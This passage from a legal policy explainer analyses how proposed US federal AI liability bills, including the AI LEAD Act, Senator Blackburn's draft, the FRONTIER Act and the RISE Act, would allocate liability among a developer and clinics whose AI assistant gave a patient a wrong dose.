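Under the bill, a company that uses an AI system would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. If the clinics had done neither, and the developer was a party to the federal lawsuit and able to pay, the court would have to dismiss the clinics from the lawsuit at their request. The patient could probably still sue them for negligence in a state court, because the bill would override only conflicting state law. If the developer was insolvent, the clinics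 could be liable in its place.

A developer might try to avoid this result by stating, as OpenAI does, that its model was not intended for medical advice, and then arguing that the clinics intentionally misused the product. That argument would be difficult to make if the developer knew what the clinics planned and trained the assistant for them anyway.

Developers could not use their contracts with customers to waive rights or unreasonably limit their liability. It is unclear whether this would rule out an indemnity from the clinics. The section on shared fault would make companies "jointly and severally liable" for the portion of harm each one caused, which is not what the term normally means.

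The bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the injury happened earlier. Developers that fine-tune models for customers today could therefore face claims under it later.

### Other proposals in Washington

Senator Marsha Blackburn published a draft with similar liability rules on March 18, 2026. Under the draft, a company that substantially modified an AI system could be liable along with its developer (Senator Blackburn's office, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*). Both could face joint and several liability if they contributed to the harm (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*). The draft would also leave ordinary state common law in place (Fox Rothschild, *Trump America AI Act Bill Sets Direction for Future US AI Regulation*, 2026), so the patient could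 still rely on cases like the one about the loader.

Manatt, in *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*, judged the draft unlikely to advance in its current form, and Blackburn had not yet formally introduced it. Two days after the draft's release, the White House announced its own framework for Congress, which differs on liability and on overriding state law, according to Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position*.

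Two other bills had also not advanced beyond introduction by August. The FRONTIER Act would require developers of the most advanced models to publish a report before deploying a new or substantially modified model. It mainly addresses catastrophic risk, so it would do little for someone injured by a wrong dose.

Unlike the AI LEAD Act, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would give some developers immunity from civil lawsuits if they met certain conditions. It is aimed at tools that professionals such as doctors use in their work. The clinics' assistant might not be covered, because it answered the patient directly and no professional checked the dose.
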